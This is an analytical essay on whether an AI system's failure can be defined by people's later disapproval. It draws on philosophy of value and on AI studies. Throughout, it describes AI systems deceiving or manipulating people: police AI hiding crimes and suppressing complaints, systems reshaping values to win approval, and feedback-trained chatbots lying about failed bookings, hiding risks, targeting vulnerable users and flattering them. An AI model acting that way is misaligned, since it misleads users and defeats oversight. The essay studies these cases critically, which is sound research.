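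Extinction is an easier case than the egrets because people can foresee it. Nobody can correctly believe that there are no people now, but someone alive in 2026 can believe that there will be none in 2100, and can dread it. That person lives in the same world as the extinction, at an earlier time. This also helps with a problem for fitting-attitude accounts of value. *The Fitting Attitudes Analysis of Value* (Hurtig 2019) argues that their defenders must explain how counterfactual disapproval of something actually bad is possible, though Hurtig does not present this as a conclusive argument. People who dread extinction are actual people with actual attitudes, so the problem returns only if nobody considers the extinction beforehand.

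Judging from a distance creates another problem. As Orsi explains, Bykvist objects that how strongly it is fitting to react to an event depends on the judge's relation to it, while the event's value does not. It may be fitting to be more upset about a recent tragedy involving a few people than about the Punic Wars, or about 100 actual deaths than about 101 merely possible ones, even though the second in each pair is arguably worse. A possible extinction five hundred years from now is both distant and uncertain, so today's judges might be less upset by it than by a much smaller present harm.

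Orsi's remedy is a veil of ignorance, behind which judges set aside who they are, what time it is and which possible world is actual. Bykvist objects that anyone contemplating a world without contemplators must know that it isn't the actual world. Orsi answers that judges can know this, provided they treat it as irrelevant.

This correction may well produce better verdicts, but they are what people would say if they followed Orsi's instructions, rather than simply what people would say. Requiring an attitude to be "fitting" takes us even further from actual opinion, since an attitude can be fitting even if nobody would have it. To count only fitting disapproval, we would need a standard for when disapproval is fitting, and people adopted the later-disapproval criterion partly to avoid needing such a standard.

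### Tying the standard to people as they are now

Onlookers also bring their own values, and someone might object that the people affected by an outcome should judge it by their own values instead. That would make them adapted judges. Policy C kills everyone, so it has adapted judges only if the system changes people's values before they die. Suppose it spends forty years persuading the 100 judges that humanity should make way for machines, and 90 come to agree. The system then kills everyone painlessly. A survey in the final week would have found that 90 approved, although the same people would have been appalled forty years earlier.

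Dispositional theories of value require the same choice between judges. They analyse value in terms of a disposition to take a favourable attitude under suitable conditions, and are the subject of a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*. In Lewis's contribution, reprinted as Lewis (2009), *Dispositional theories of value*, values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Lewis notes that this raises the questions of which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

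Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, uses a simple scheme in which an action is wrong if and only if any being of a certain sort, considering it under certain conditions, would disapprove. The later-disapproval criterion has a similar form. The beings are the judges, and one of the conditions is that they consider the action afterwards.

An account is non-rigid if the reactions it relies on vary with the action being judged. On one such account, an action is wrong if members of the agent's own society at the time would disapprove of it. Vallentyne objects that if something in the atmosphere changed people's characters so that they approved of torture for fun, this account would make such torture permissible for them. The 90 people who welcome extinction raise the same problem, except that the system being judged caused the change in them.

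The remedy is rigidification, which uses one fixed set of judges and conditions for every case. In one version, whether an action is wrong depends on how members of the speaker's society, as they actually are when the speaker makes the claim, would respond to it. If we would condemn torture for fun, it is wrong even in a world where everybody approves of it. If we fix the judges in the later-disapproval criterion as people alive now, the system has failed whether it kills the 100 judges at once or persuades them first.

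It is unclear why people alive now should set the standard for every possible future. In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley raise a related objection to definitions that tie value to human beings. They argue that we already understand words like "moral" and "value", and that ordinary usage does not restrict them in this way, so a definition that does is a substantive claim that we can reject. One can reply that a standard based on human reactions still lets people care about anything. Readers who condemn the last man, for example, are objecting to the killing of animals and plants. But this reply does not help any kind of creature that present people would be indifferent to, because the standard would not count its destruction as bad.

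Rigidification might also preserve our mistakes. Many people in 1700 accepted slavery, and if they had tied the standard to their own reactions, an outcome that abolished slavery could have counted as a failure. A defender can reply that the standard depends on the reactions of whoever is speaking, so the mistakes of 1700 don't bind us. But an AI system may keep running for generations, and someone then has to decide which generation's reactions it should use. If its designers update the standard as values change, they bring back the problem of adapted judges.

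Another reply is to suppose that the judges are fully informed, rational and benevolent. This would probably deal with the case of slavery. But Vallentyne points out that without limits on which judges we may imagine, any property can be defined by responses. For instance, we could define a square thing as whatever a perfect squareness-detector would perceive as square. If we similarly imagine judges who disapprove of all and only the real failures, the criterion is correct but useless, because we have to know what a failure is before we can say what the judges think. So we have to idealise the judges less than this, and they may then still make some mistakes.

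According to Svavarsdóttir's *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (2020), Lewis denied that we could be mistaken in this way. He held that values cannot differ from what we are disposed to value, and he challenged critics to describe in detail how they could. Svavarsdóttir suggests the example of someone who cares about keeping their surroundings extremely clean and neat but doubts that this is of great value. She concludes that Lewis does not succeed in defending the theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept, but that it might instead be defended as a proposal to reform the concept. That option is more attractive for the later-disapproval criterion, which is already a proposal about how to use the word "failure". Its users would still have to accept that the chosen judges, under the chosen conditions, cannot be wrong.

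They would also have to accept something close to a true objective. Vallentyne argues that rigid accounts are a form of objectivism, and he compares them with the word "water". We pick out water as the stuff that we drink and that flows in rivers, but the word refers to H2O, which would still be water if people drank something else. Similarly, we use our reactions to pick out certain features of actions, such as causing pain, and those features then make actions wrong however anyone reacts. The argument assumes that two properties are identical if they necessarily occur together, though he acknowledges other ways to count properties.

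If Vallentyne is right, the rigidified criterion measures outcomes against a fixed standard, regardless of later reactions. That makes it much like V, except that it may have gaps, because Vallentyne allows that an action may be neither permissible nor impermissible if the judges disagree about it.

### What becomes of hindsight

For policy C, none of this matters much. Almost anyone alive today would condemn it after reading a one-sentence description, and better information would be unlikely to change their minds. It matters more for outcomes that are hard to judge in advance. People today would probably disagree with one another about the population that dwindles contentedly over several centuries, and their answers might also depend on whether the description emphasized the contentment or the empty cities at the end.

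A description also misled the shopper in Liang and colleagues' example, but the shopper could correct the rating once the product arrived, whereas nobody can correct a verdict after extinction. The proposed advance judges are meant to give people a better forecast of the consequences, which could make their verdicts more accurate. But people today, or idealised versions of them, would still be judging a possible future without the knowledge of actual consequences that made later disapproval worth counting.

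## What if people survive but cannot object, or have come to approve?

People who survive an outcome can judge it in hindsight, which nobody can do after extinction. But their hindsight helps little in applying the later-disapproval criterion if nobody hears their objections, or if the outcome has changed them so much that they no longer object.

### Complaints that nobody records

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a widely discussed blog post, describes an AI disaster without a sudden takeover. To get Bob to vote for Alice, an AI system can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly score the answer. Machine learning therefore makes measurable goals much easier to pursue than the things people care about. For example, it is easier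 to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise reported life satisfaction than to help people live well.

One of Christiano's examples is very close to the criterion. Police forces try to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. He suggests that AI-driven law enforcement would eventually do this by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens into a false sense of security.

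Suppose an AI system runs the police in our community of 100 judges. After a year, 10 of them complain openly and another 45 disapprove but are afraid to complain. Another 30 would disapprove if they knew about crimes the system has hidden, and the last 15 are content either way. The complaints file shows 10 per cent disapproval, but 55 per cent of the judges disapprove. If failure means disapproval by a majority, the criterion detects this failure only if it counts the verdicts people hold, including those nobody has recorded. Counting only recorded verdicts also makes complaints a proxy for disapproval, so Goodhart's law applies to the criterion itself.

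Counting the verdicts people hold, even silently, deals with fear but not with deception. If the system hides more crimes the next year, and 20 of the silent critics come to believe that the streets are safe, disapproval falls to 35 per cent. The system now passes, although the streets are no safer. Christiano gives a similar example of investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has had an impact. The investors sincerely approve, but because they believe something false. We could instead count what people would think if they knew the facts, but that verdict would be hypothetical.

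Christiano also warns that there may be no point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense it, but intellectual elites would be unsure, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. People could also reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. If he is right, a majority might never disapprove, even though people were losing their ability to influence the future.

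### Losing influence while staying comfortable

Christiano's post has little concrete detail, as its commenters pointed out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of how such a loss of influence could happen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and because these systems need people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably willing to cooperate. If AI systems did the work and the fighting, that reason would weaken. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so can be less responsive to their citizens.

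In the scenario called absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The criterion handles this case well if it counts people's judgments even when nobody listens to them, since hungry people will disapprove.

Relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their share of influence, is harder to classify. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but the important decisions would no longer depend on them. A judge might approve of daily life but disapprove of having no say in it, and the criterion doesn't settle which judgment counts as the verdict on the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues think that even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level, humanity would suffer an enormous loss of potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends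 they had chosen. Their assessment doesn't depend on whether any survivor would agree with it.

Kulveit and colleagues also point out that culture shapes what people want. The modern Western idea that individual freedom is central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. This is a problem for Kulveit and colleagues' definition of alignment, the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. If AI systems created a culture that taught people to want whatever an AI-run economy provided, alignment by this definition would improve while people lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues answer that we can still study how different cultures affect human welfare. This is reasonable, but it treats welfare as a standard separate from what people want, and the later-disapproval criterion has no such standard.

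The criterion also requires attributing the outcome to a particular AI system, and gradual disempowerment might not have a single cause. Suppose each of the 100 judges owns an AI system that gives its owner a benefit worth 3 points but takes influence over public affairs worth 0.1 points from every judge, including the owner. Each owner gains 2.9 points from their own system and approves of it. Together, the systems take 10 points from each judge, so everyone ends up 7 points worse off and dislikes the result. If only the owner judges each system, none has failed. If all 100 judge each system, 99 of them have lost 0.1 points because of it, but they are unlikely to notice so small a loss or trace it to that system.

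Some critics doubt that events would unfold this way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But mass unemployment or political conflict might disrupt the firms and governments that build AI systems, which could give people time to object while their objections still counted.

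Another reply is that people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people who refuse to use AI would lose out to those who do, and that protecting people's influence in one area can weaken it in another. For instance, a state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

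AI advisers loyal to individual people might help. Kulveit and colleagues include something like this among their possible remedies, though they don't think aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is enough. Honest advisers would at least counter the deception in Christiano's examples by letting people know what was happening to them. The criterion would then give the right result for disempowerment, even if nobody could act on it.

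### Outcomes that people cannot understand

Honest advice helps only if people can understand it. In Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, humans serve ants as a superintelligent AI system might serve humans. In one of its imagined memoirs, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten the colonies, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land and release them next to colonies for the satisfaction of killing them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. Conitzer says that if the ants understood this, they would consider it worse than having no humans around, but they have no concept of an anteater farm and nobody could explain it to them. The ants can at most object to anteaters, so they cannot judge the policy that produces them.

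In a later memoir, humans set up a council to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this, and Conitzer doubts that such questions have meaningful answers. The comparison assumes that a superintelligent AI system would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants. If the gap were narrower, people might understand enough of a summary to judge the outcome, but they would be relying on whoever wrote it.

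### Three kinds of dystopia

The philosopher Toby Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as one of the main types of existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Dystopia*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a dystopia as a civilisation devoid of most value. It lists Ord's three kinds of unrecoverable dystopia, which differ in how many of the people living in them want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one.

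The entry takes its example of an undesired dystopia from the blogger Scott Alexander. In his imagined society, everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but nobody dares to be the first to stop. If the criterion counts the verdicts people hold, it classes this society as a failure. But an observer who inferred those verdicts from people's behaviour would see perfect compliance and might conclude that they approved.

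George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the best-known enforced dystopia. Whether such a world counts as a failure under the criterion depends on who judges. If 5 of our 100 judges rule the other 95, who all disapprove, a majority has disapproved and the system has failed. If the only judges are the officials who ordered the system, it has succeeded. At the end of the novel, after months of torture, the hero loves the leader he used to hate. A regime that did this to everyone would turn an enforced dystopia into a desired one.

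If an outcome counts as a failure only if a majority disapproves, a desired dystopia is not a failure, because most people want it. The entry still calls it a dystopia because of the value it lacks. A defender of the criterion might reply that outsiders have no business condemning a world that most of its inhabitants want. This reply has some force, because what counts as a dystopia depends on one's moral theory. The entry points out that under classical utilitarianism, a world where everyone permanently lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries might be a dystopia, because far more happiness was possible. Many people would disagree with the utilitarian and side with the inhabitants of that world.

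### The unconscious outsourcers

It is harder to side with the inhabitants in the entry's own example of a desired dystopia, which comes from a 2004 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People gradually hand over their activities to AI agents or to uploads, which are computer emulations of human minds. The result could be a world without consciousness, either because computers cannot support it or because competition eliminates it. Competition might do so if, for example, a mind that simply represented its goals ran more efficiently than one that felt pleasure and pain. The society could be more intricate and technologically advanced than any today, but Bostrom says that "in a sense, this would be an uninhabited society". Its members might still insist that they were conscious and that their lives were worth living.

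The criterion's implications depend on whether something without experiences can approve. If approval only means reasoning, speaking and acting in certain ways, the outsourcers approve and their society passes unanimously. If approval requires experience, the society has no judges. Nobody disapproves, so it still passes on the literal reading, and it fails only under the reversed burden, which requires approval from the people who were there at the start. We could not use a survey to find out whether the outsourcers really approved, since they would give the same answers either way.

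The entry notes that this outcome might not be a catastrophe under suffering-focused ethics, which gives priority to preventing suffering, because nobody in this society suffers. Someone who thinks well-being doesn't require consciousness could also regard the outsourcers as living good lives. But people who hold either view would judge the society by the suffering or well-being in it, so they don't have to rely on what the outsourcers say about it.

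### Who may judge after a replacement?

The outsourcers are an example of replacement. Replacement can leave the same people with new values, create people who would not otherwise have existed, or leave AI successors as the only judges. The reasons for counting the judges' verdicts differ in each case.

People whose values have changed have a strong claim to judge an AI system, because they have lived through the consequences. Excluding them all would also lose much of what makes hindsight useful. A man who despised gardening until an AI system persuaded him to try it may now know something he didn't before. But a rule that lets him judge by his new values also admits the 90 judges whom a system spent forty years persuading that humanity should make way for machines. Judging by people's original values would exclude those 90 judges' verdict, but it would also exclude what the gardener has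 learned.

New people have a claim to judge the outcome because they live with it. If an AI system redesigns a city, different couples will meet there, and a century later most of the residents may owe their existence to the redesign. If they can't judge it, nobody can judge any outcome that lasts longer than a lifetime. Owing their existence to the redesign doesn't oblige them to approve of it. Someone whose grandparents met because of a war can be glad to be alive and still condemn the war. Their main weakness as judges is that they never experienced what the redesign destroyed. Their approval is worthless if the system selected them for being easy to please, as in the earlier example where it killed the 100 judges and raised 100 contented successors.

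In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a future in which humans have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". Humans would eventually be unable to reverse the change, because almost all of the "people" (his quotation marks) doing anything in the world would not want it reversed. The criterion refers to people, so its wording excludes AI successors, but the wording isn't a reason to exclude them. If they have no experiences, we can exclude them because nothing matters to them. But if they are conscious and can be harmed, excluding them because they are not human looks like the human chauvinism that Routley and Routley criticised.

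Giving each of them an equal vote doesn't work either. Suppose an AI system creates 9,900 successors, who all approve of the outcome, while all 100 human judges disapprove. Only 1 per cent then disapprove, and the system passes because it has created a majority in its own favour. This objection would be just as strong if the 9,900 were human. A more principled reason to discount their approval is that it was produced by the act they are judging, which is also true of the 90 converts' approval.

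### Consent after the fact

Philosophers in the 1970s discussed a similar problem when they asked whether later consent can justify paternalism. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with someone mainly for that person's own welfare. Her justification for such acts starts from consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, reports that Carter's condition is met if the person explicitly consents before or after the interference, or is afterwards disposed to consent when asked or told a relevant fact. For example, a stranger you drag away from an unsafe bridge may consent as soon as you explain the danger.

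Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, suggested that parents who restrict a child are wagering that the child will later see the wisdom of it. This wager is a poor safeguard if the parents can also control what the child comes to think.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that consent is different from approval or gratitude. He takes consenting afterwards to mean that you don't mind what someone did, in the sense that you give up your right to complain or seek compensation. In his example, a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You can be glad of the result and still demand compensation for the bag. The later-disapproval criterion counts verdicts on outcomes, so an AI system that threw your bag into the river would pass if you sincerely approved of the outcome, even if you didn't excuse the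 system for what it did.

Interference may be justified even without later consent. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, if the person on the bridge condemns you for intervening, you were still right to intervene, provided you didn't know they would object. Only interfering again would be wrong. This resembles Großmann's view that we should judge an act by what someone could have known at the time.

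The more serious question is whether later consent is enough to justify an act. If it is, anyone can justify an assault on another person's mind by making sure the victim ends up agreeing with it. This is the brainwashing objection, and Chwang lists mind control among the four most important objections to subsequent consent.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines two people of sound mind who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. A psychological process could convert each to the other's view against their will, and both would later sincerely accept their new beliefs. Rawls says we may not do this to them. His example also shows why later acceptance is weak evidence that a change was for the better. If a Catholic's acceptance of atheism showed that atheism was better, the atheist's acceptance of Catholicism would show the opposite.

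Chwang argues that each objection to later consent either applies equally to prior consent or applies to neither. For example, someone could brainwash a patient into consenting before an operation as well as after it. We disregard prior consent obtained that way, but we still accept prior consent in general. This defends later consent in principle, but the timing still matters when we judge an AI system. Consent given before the system has acted on the judges is free of its influence, whereas later approval always comes after the system has had a chance to shape it.

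### Approval that the act itself produced

The obvious answer to the brainwashing objection is to not count approval of an outcome if the act that caused the outcome also caused the approval. This rules out the approval of Rawls's converts, the 90 judges who welcome machines and the 9,900 successors.

The condition also seems to rule out most people's approval of their own schooling. Suppose 100 children attend a school that teaches them to value books and argument, and at thirty, 90 of them are glad they went. Many of the 90 would never have cared about books without the school, so the school produced their approval. If the condition covers any approval that would not exist without the act, it rules out theirs along with the approval of people who were brainwashed. It would even rule out a patient's approval of the operation that saved her life, since without the operation she would not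 be alive to approve.

So whether approval counts must depend on how the act produced it. Perhaps it should count if the act gave people information and skills to judge for themselves, but not if it bypassed their judgment. The conversion process in Rawls's example clearly fails this test. A good school largely passes, because it teaches pupils to question what they hear, and some of the 10 critics may have learned there how to argue against it. But schools also instil habits and loyalties in children who are too young to assess them. An AI system might win people over with arguments that were each reasonable while withholding the best counterarguments. The test separates clear cases of teaching from clear cases of brainwashing, but much of what an AI system might do to people's values would fall in between.

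Approval is evidence of a good outcome only if people would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. If a process leaves 95 per cent of people approving whether the outcome is good or bad, their approval is no evidence that it is good. If 80 per cent of former pupils approve of good schools and 40 per cent approve of bad ones, a former pupil's approval doubles the odds that the school was good. Approval that comes from education can therefore be evidence in a way that approval from brainwashing is not.

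To estimate these percentages, however, we need a way to tell good schools from bad ones that doesn't rely on their pupils' approval. We can look for one if we treat later disapproval as evidence of failure, but not if we define failure as later disapproval, because then an outcome that all the judges approve of cannot be bad.

Rawls's own safeguard does not depend on where the approval came from. According to Carter, Rawls requires paternalism to fit the person's permanent aims and preferences or, if nobody knows these, the "primary goods", which are things such as liberty and income that are useful whatever a person's aims. This test handles education fairly well, because young children have few settled aims and schooling can be justified by giving them things that will be useful in almost any life. The forced conversion fails the test because it overrides aims that the two people already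 have. But whether an act meets Rawls's requirement does not depend on what anyone thinks of it later. Steiner would also doubt that there is a privileged way to identify a person's permanent aims.

Anyone who keeps the condition also needs a rule for the approvals it disqualifies. If an AI system converts 90 of the 100 judges and we exclude those 90, the remaining 10 all disapprove and the system fails. If it converts all 100, no verdicts remain, just as after extinction, and the reversed burden again makes the system fail because nobody's approval counts. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems produce most of the culture that forms people's values. Almost every approval in that world would be partly shaped by those systems, so a strict version of the condition would class nearly every outcome as a failure, including the good ones.

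## How good is later judgement in studies of AI systems?

Some studies of AI systems include an independent check on people's verdicts, which was missing for former pupils' approval of their schools. The researchers knew facts that the people judging did not, such as whether a television had the feature a customer needed. We can therefore see when hindsight corrects a mistaken verdict and when it does not, at least for small outcomes over short periods.

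### Shoppers who find out what they bought

Liang and colleagues tested their proposal on chatbots that advise shoppers. Each simulated shop stocks three versions of a product. The chatbot has a full list of prices and features. The customer can't see the features but has one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and must ask the chatbot which versions meet it.

The true utility of a visit depends on what the customer buys. Leaving without buying anything scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying something suitable scores the price of the cheapest suitable version divided by the price the customer paid. If two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores about 0.77.

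During training, a judge compares two conversations and picks the better one, either immediately or, in the hindsight version, after an AI model has simulated the outcomes. The chatbot's claims don't affect whether the simulated television has 8K resolution, so with hindsight, exaggerating no longer helps its conversation get picked. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation contains errors, as long as the errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer.

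Another AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, was the judge during training. One chatbot trained on Llama's immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately, true utility was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues also checked the AI judge against 30 people per scenario, and the majority agreed with it every time, but they tested only 10 scenarios.

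They also ran an experiment in which 200 people shopped with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service right after deciding what to do. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, as a measure of regret.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
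|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people liked the two chatbots about equally. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, these first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so they were useless for judging its advice. A few minutes later, the same people rated it more than a point lower. These ratings from human judges are good evidence for hindsight.

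The conditions for later judgement were also close to ideal. The experimenters gave each participant a requirement, so the chatbot could not change what they were supposed to want. They then told buyers the one fact that mattered. Nobody was buying a real television, and the median participant finished in under five minutes. People can evidently correct a false prediction when they learn the truth and still have the standard they started with.

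Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings get closer to the truth as judges see more of the future. In their model, each step is worth between r_min and r_max and counts γ times as much as the one before. If judges see N steps ahead, their estimate of the difference in value between two ways of acting is within γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ) of the true difference. With γ = 0.9 and steps worth between 0 and 1, the error is at most 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and about 0.05 for N = 50.

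The error shrinks because the model discounts distant events. A harm at step 60 counts for about 0.2 per cent as much as the same harm today, so missing it adds almost nothing to the error. Such discounting is sensible for a dishwasher but less so for outcomes that unfold over generations. The proof also assumes that the person's preferences never change.

### Consequences that the judge never sees

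Hindsight failed in one of the simulated shops. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three models had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that only the $950 model was suitable, so the customer bought it. The racks adjust as promised, so the customer sees no reason to complain, despite having paid $180 more than necessary. Liang and colleagues explain that their hindsight was partial, because it did not cover the products the customer had turned down. In a simulation they can also reveal the outcome of every choice, but real customers rarely learn how their other options would have turned out.

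Earlier experiments had shown that a chatbot can learn to exploit what its users don't know. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.

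Williams and colleagues then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but it began to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the trip. Asking users later would reveal the lie, since a traveller without a ticket soon finds out, but it would probably not reveal the discouragement, because someone who stays at home never discovers that the booking failed.

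Waiting can also make ratings worse if the benefits of an action come before the harm. In another task, a simulated user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. A user who goes ahead enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. These users gave their ratings just after the enjoyable consequence, and a smoker asked thirty years later might answer differently. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the task is unrealistic, but a more realistic one would still have the problem of when to ask.

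They also varied the share of users who would reward bad advice. In simulated therapy conversations, even when only 2 per cent of users would do so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. If 100 judges used this chatbot, none would disapprove at that point, because 98 would have received appropriate advice and the other two would approve of the advice that harmed them.

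All these users were AI models following instructions, and most of the experiments used an eight-billion-parameter chatbot that is now old and small. The results therefore show what training can produce if some users give misguided ratings, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough, and their 2 per cent result supports this.

### Regret and continued belief in real conversations

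*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. This is narrower than the disempowerment of a whole society and can happen in a single conversation. Transcripts seldom show what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot that confirms a user's suspicion of a government plot creates severe potential for false belief, whether or not the user is convinced.

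Severe potential was rare. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations for false beliefs, the most common type, and in even fewer for value judgements and actions. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for actualised cases, where the text contained signs that the harm had happened. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a decision a week later may never tell the chatbot.

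The researchers checked whether users liked such conversations by using a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average for all three types, but ratings of the actualised cases were sharply split.

Users who had adopted false beliefs gave their conversations above-average ratings. In the December sample, a summary of about 50 such cases describes people who came to believe in conspiracies or secret surveillance and acted on these beliefs, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Some lost money or became isolated. Most still believed what the chatbot had confirmed, and some thanked it.

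Conversations in which users had acted against their own values got ratings well below average. Another summary of about 50 December cases describes people who sent messages the chatbot had written or coached them to write, often to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once. They felt the words were not theirs and wished they had trusted their intuition.

A natural explanation is that hindsight corrected the error only where the judges had kept their own view. Someone who sends a chatbot's message to a partner still knows roughly how they would have put it, and can compare the two. Someone who now believes that the neighbours are spies no longer has the outlook that would make this belief seem mistaken, and may even take the damage as further proof. The shoppers are like the message senders, because their requirement stayed the same while they learned what they had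 bought.

The difference might also be partly due to how quickly consequences appear. A hurt reply to a message can arrive within minutes, whereas no single event refutes a conspiracy theory. The regretful users complained both that the message did damage and that it did not feel like their own, so the summaries are consistent with either explanation.

Part of the contrast also comes from how Sharma and colleagues identified cases. They treated expressions of regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values, so those cases were bound to include regret, and their low ratings are unsurprising. A user who was happy with a message that misrepresented them would probably not appear in the count. The result for false beliefs is more informative because the researchers could identify those cases by what people did on the basis of a false belief, whether or not they regretted it. Most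 of those people had not changed their minds.

The same method relies on users recognising the harm during the conversation, so it can hardly detect a change of values that leaves someone content. It would miss the 90 judges who came to welcome humanity's replacement. Sharma and colleagues found no actualised cases of inauthentic value judgement in the December sample, but they warn against concluding that none occurred. A few such cases evidently did appear among the rated conversations, where they scored well below average, presumably because those users had come to regret the judgement.

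The ratings have other weaknesses as evidence. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. People who rate a chatbot may also differ from those who don't. AI models classified the conversations, and more than 95 per cent of their labels were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Many labels could still be wrong between "mild" and "moderate", the boundary the researchers used to analyse ratings. They add that high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case the users are not mistaken by their own standards.

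High ratings do not automatically make chatbots worse, either. Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, then use it to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. When they selected the reply it scored highest from as many as 32, the share of disempowering replies did not change substantially. The preference model did not strongly reward such replies or reliably discourage them.

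### Did the chatbot change the verdict?

Transcripts also can't show whether the users would have held the same views without the chatbot. Many of the people with false beliefs already had suspicions, and the chatbot more often agreed with them than invented something new. Researchers need to assign people to different chatbots at random to establish influence.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 2,405 participants. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement or flattery. The researchers first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in detail.

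In one of them, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined being the person who had posted about it online. Readers of the original post had judged that the poster was in the wrong. Participants then read an AI response that either agreed with those readers or took the poster's side. Those who read the supportive response rated the poster's behaviour about 2 points closer to "right" on a 7-point scale.

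In the other experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about 1 point closer to "right" and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9 per cent higher and were more willing to use it again.

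The chatbot clearly affected how people judged their own past behaviour. It is less clear whether the agreeable version made their judgement worse in the live experiment, because no one had independently established who was right in each conflict. The comparison chatbot was biased in the opposite direction, and no group talked to a neutral chatbot or to none, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The original readers' verdict provides an outside standard for the dispute that participants only read about, but that dispute was not the participants' own.

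People seemed to have trouble noticing the flattery. Some described the agreeable chatbot as objective or unbiased, about as often as people who had talked to the critical chatbot described that one this way. Cheng and colleagues suggest preferences may change once people know a chatbot is flattering them. Their participants learned about the manipulation in a debriefing after giving their ratings. A second rating at that point, like the one Liang and colleagues collected, would have tested whether knowing about an influence is enough to undo it.

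### From a single chat to a changed society

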